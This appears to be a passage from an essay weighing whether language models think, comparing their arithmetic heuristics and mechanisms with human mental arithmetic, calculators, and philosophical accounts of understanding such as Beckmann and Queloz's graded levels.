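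Yalin Chen and Jamie Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, defend the older view. They looked at a later experiment by the same group, in which adults answered 1 + 4 and 4 + 1 about 69 milliseconds faster than 2 + 3 and 3 + 2. The group had proposed that people count through both numbers from the beginning, but then all four sums would take five steps and should be equally fast. Chen and Campbell show that a model in which similar remembered facts interfere with each other predicts the times for these small sums well.

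Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) reply in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?* that the interference model fits only some of the data. The model also predicts that solution times will rise for somewhat larger problems, such as 2 + 6 and 3 + 7, but in the experiment they hardly changed. Automatic counting can explain this if it works only for numbers up to 4, about as many items as people can hold in attention at once.

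More recent studies haven't settled the dispute. *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children* reports that children at both ages took longer on larger sums of two different numbers, without the change in pattern that automatic counting predicts. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* reports that a brain region's response to the size of very small sums grows stronger with age, and interprets this as a sign that counting becomes automatic.

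Either result is a problem for the argument that using heuristics isn't thinking. If adults remember that 2 + 3 is 5, then people, who certainly think, answer some sums from a table. If they count automatically, then they are wrong about their method, because they report simply remembering the answer. In that case, a language model that misdescribes how it does arithmetic is making a mistake that people also make.

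### Rational shortcuts

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that relying on heuristics can be rational. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, a person can check one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, such as whether either city is the national capital, and decide on the first clue that separates them. In 1996, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this method on German cities and found that it did as well as statistical methods that weighed every clue. Ignoring information can even improve a judgment, because a method that uses every clue may also pick up accidental patterns in the data.

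Gigerenzer's work is a good reason not to treat every heuristic as a poor substitute for thought, but it only partly supports counting the arithmetic neurons' heuristics as thinking. His heuristics suit problems where people can't calculate the right answer, whereas a short procedure always finds the answer to 226 − 68. His heuristics also save effort by using very few clues, while Llama3-8B uses thousands of neurons for arithmetic. On his account, people are rational partly because they choose a heuristic that suits the situation. Different problems activate different neurons in a single pass, but researchers haven't found a step at which the network chooses between methods.

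People can also check a doubtful answer and try another method. Someone who gets 168 for 226 − 68 can add 68 back, see that the total is 236, and switch to column subtraction. Even the children in Siegler's model do a simple version of this when they count because no remembered answer is strong enough. A network in a single pass runs each layer once and can't start again.

But a single pass should be compared with a person's immediate answer, before any checking. A language model that writes out its working can also add 68 back, notice the discrepancy and try another method. Studying the neurons that produce one token can't show how reliably it does this, because the checking happens over long stretches of text.

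Explaining is a more complicated case, because it can mean saying how you got an answer or showing why it is right. People may not know how they got 5 from 2 + 3, but they can show that 5 is right, for example by laying out two coins and then three more. A language model can write such a justification too, but we can't tell from the evidence about its arithmetic neurons whether it understands what it has written.

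### A calculator and two pupils

A pocket calculator subtracts 68 from 226 with a clean algorithm that works for any two numbers that fit on its display. Few people would say that the calculator thinks, and if it doesn't, running a clean algorithm isn't sufficient for thinking. If we said that it does think, but only about sums, we would have to say the same of the mechanical adding machines of the seventeenth century. The word would then no longer mark the difference people had in mind when they asked whether language models think.

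A pupil who recites from the times tables that 7 × 8 is 56 hasn't thought out the answer, any more than a singer thinks out the next line of a familiar song. If the same pupil has forgotten 7 × 9 and adds 7 to 56 to get 63, that is thinking, although it begins with a memorized fact.

Another pupil does 226 − 68 by rounding both numbers to the nearest ten, which gives 230 − 70 = 160. The pupil then works out that the answer must end in 8 and picks the number closest to 160 that does, which is 158. Most teachers would say this pupil had thought about the problem, but the method is only a heuristic. For 225 − 64, it gives an estimate of 230 − 60 = 170 and a last digit of 1, so the pupil answers 171 instead of 161.

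The method becomes exact if the pupil rounds to the nearest five instead of the nearest ten. Then 225 − 64 becomes 225 − 65 = 160, and the closest number that ends in 1 is 161. Rounding a whole number to the nearest five changes it by at most 2, so the estimate is off by at most 4, which is close enough for the last digit to always determine the answer. The pupil now has an algorithm, but it would be strange to say that the pupil started thinking only after switching from tens to fives, so a clean algorithm doesn't seem necessary for thinking either.

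A pupil who understands why the method works, namely that only one number close to the estimate has the right last digit, gets more credit than one who follows the steps by rote. The same is true of column subtraction, where a pupil who knows what borrowing is for gets more credit than one who doesn't. The objection that the pupil gets credit for understanding therefore applies to algorithms as well as heuristics.

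Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama3-8B also combine approximate sizes with last digits, so their steps are more like those of the pupil who estimates than those of the one who recites. But the studies of these models didn't test whether anything in the networks represents why those steps give the right answer.

### Degrees of understanding

If thinking depends on understanding, it would help to know what a network needs in order to understand something. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025) think that whether a network understands has no single yes-or-no answer. They start from a common idea in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and describe three levels at which a network can do this.

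At the level they call conceptual understanding, a network connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, one feature in an earlier Claude model is active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. In state-of-the-world understanding, the network connects such features into facts and keeps those facts up to date. Their main example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. It keeps an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered the record, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

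Principled understanding, the highest level, replaces a collection of facts with a principle that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's example is the small network that switched from stored answers to the Clock algorithm as it learned to add modulo 113.

Language models are harder to place on this scale because they run mechanisms of every quality at the same time. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and give the parallel mechanisms for ordinary addition as an example. They compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

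A sound mechanism in a model can be outweighed by others. Some models contain a circuit for checking whether an argument is logically valid, but they are still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions". People make this mistake too. According to Beckmann and Queloz, people differ from models because they can override their heuristics and they try to explain as much as possible with a few principles.

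The calculator is a problem for this view because its adding circuit also applies one general principle to a huge number of sums. It therefore seems to meet most of the conditions for principled understanding that Beckmann and Queloz apply to the small network. They could say that only the network discovered its principle, but Block's accidental machine suggests that a mechanism's history doesn't change whether it is intelligent. If they set history aside, they have to accept either that calculators understand addition in a very thin sense, or that the small network needs something more to count as understanding it.

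Beckmann and Queloz recognize part of this difficulty. They call the network's understanding "crystallized" because training has fixed it and the network can't later discover the principle behind a new kind of problem. They call the ability to do so "fluid" understanding. Most people probably expect a thinker to have this ability, which a pocket calculator lacks.

A graded view may also postpone the question instead of answering it. It can rank the addition circuit above a memorized list, but it doesn't settle how much understanding, or what kind, amounts to thinking. It is still more informative than a "yes" or "no", because it can describe both an achievement and its limits, as in "This model uses the same neurons for sums, months and hours, but fails on slightly longer numbers."

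### Heuristics all the way down

Some interpretability researchers suspect that neural networks work entirely by composing heuristics. On this hypothesis, every layer applies many simple rules, later layers apply further rules to the results, and what looks like reasoning is a long chain of these rules. The hypothesis is partly a research strategy. Its supporters hope that looking for a network's rules will be an easier way to understand it than trying to list every concept it represents.

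The hypothesis could support opposite conclusions about thinking equally well. A sceptic could say that networks never think because they contain only heuristics. Someone else could say that thinking is nothing more than many heuristics working together.

The claim that a language model does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics may be impossible to refute. Anyone can break any computation down into simple rules if they allow enough of them, so even a pocket calculator's algorithm would count as a bag of heuristics.

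Supporters could make the hypothesis testable by limiting what counts as a heuristic. For example, they could require that people can understand each one without referring to more than a few others in the same layer. But the hypothesis would then fail for at least some networks. In the small networks that add by filling the area under a curve with rectangles, a neuron's role makes sense only alongside the many others with the same frequency.

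Shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, provide a test outside arithmetic. When GPT-4 decoded them by writing out its steps, it was especially good at shifts of 13 places, the most common online, as expected if it had learned rules from common examples. But it also did better with small shifts than with large ones, and much better with shifts of one place than their rarity would suggest. That looks more like a general procedure in which each extra step adds a risk of error.

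A supporter of the hypothesis can answer that GPT-4 has a heuristic for moving a letter one place and uses it repeatedly. That may well be true, but a rule that a system applies as many times as the problem requires is what most people mean by an algorithm. On this reading, the claim that GPT-4 uses "only heuristics" doesn't rule out that it uses an algorithm.

### One sum and the whole system

Whether a system worked out a particular answer and whether it can think are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur:

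| Case | Works out this answer? | Thinks in general? |
|---|---|---|
| A printed table of sums | no | no |
| A pocket calculator | yes | no, on the usual view |
| An adult who remembers that 2 + 3 is 5 | no | yes |
| A pupil who combines an estimate with a last digit | yes | yes |

The studies of neurons and circuits mostly address whether a model works out a particular answer, such as 158 for 226 − 68, or already has it stored. The model works out the answer if it has to combine information about 226 and 68 to reach it, and a bag of heuristics can do that.

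To learn whether the whole model thinks, researchers would have to look at abilities that a calculator lacks. These include noticing that an answer is implausible, switching methods, recognizing that a question about a journal's volume number calls for addition, and finding the principle behind an unfamiliar problem. A model could have only some of these abilities. It could also have all of them and still add badly in a single pass, just as many people who are bad at mental arithmetic think well about other things.
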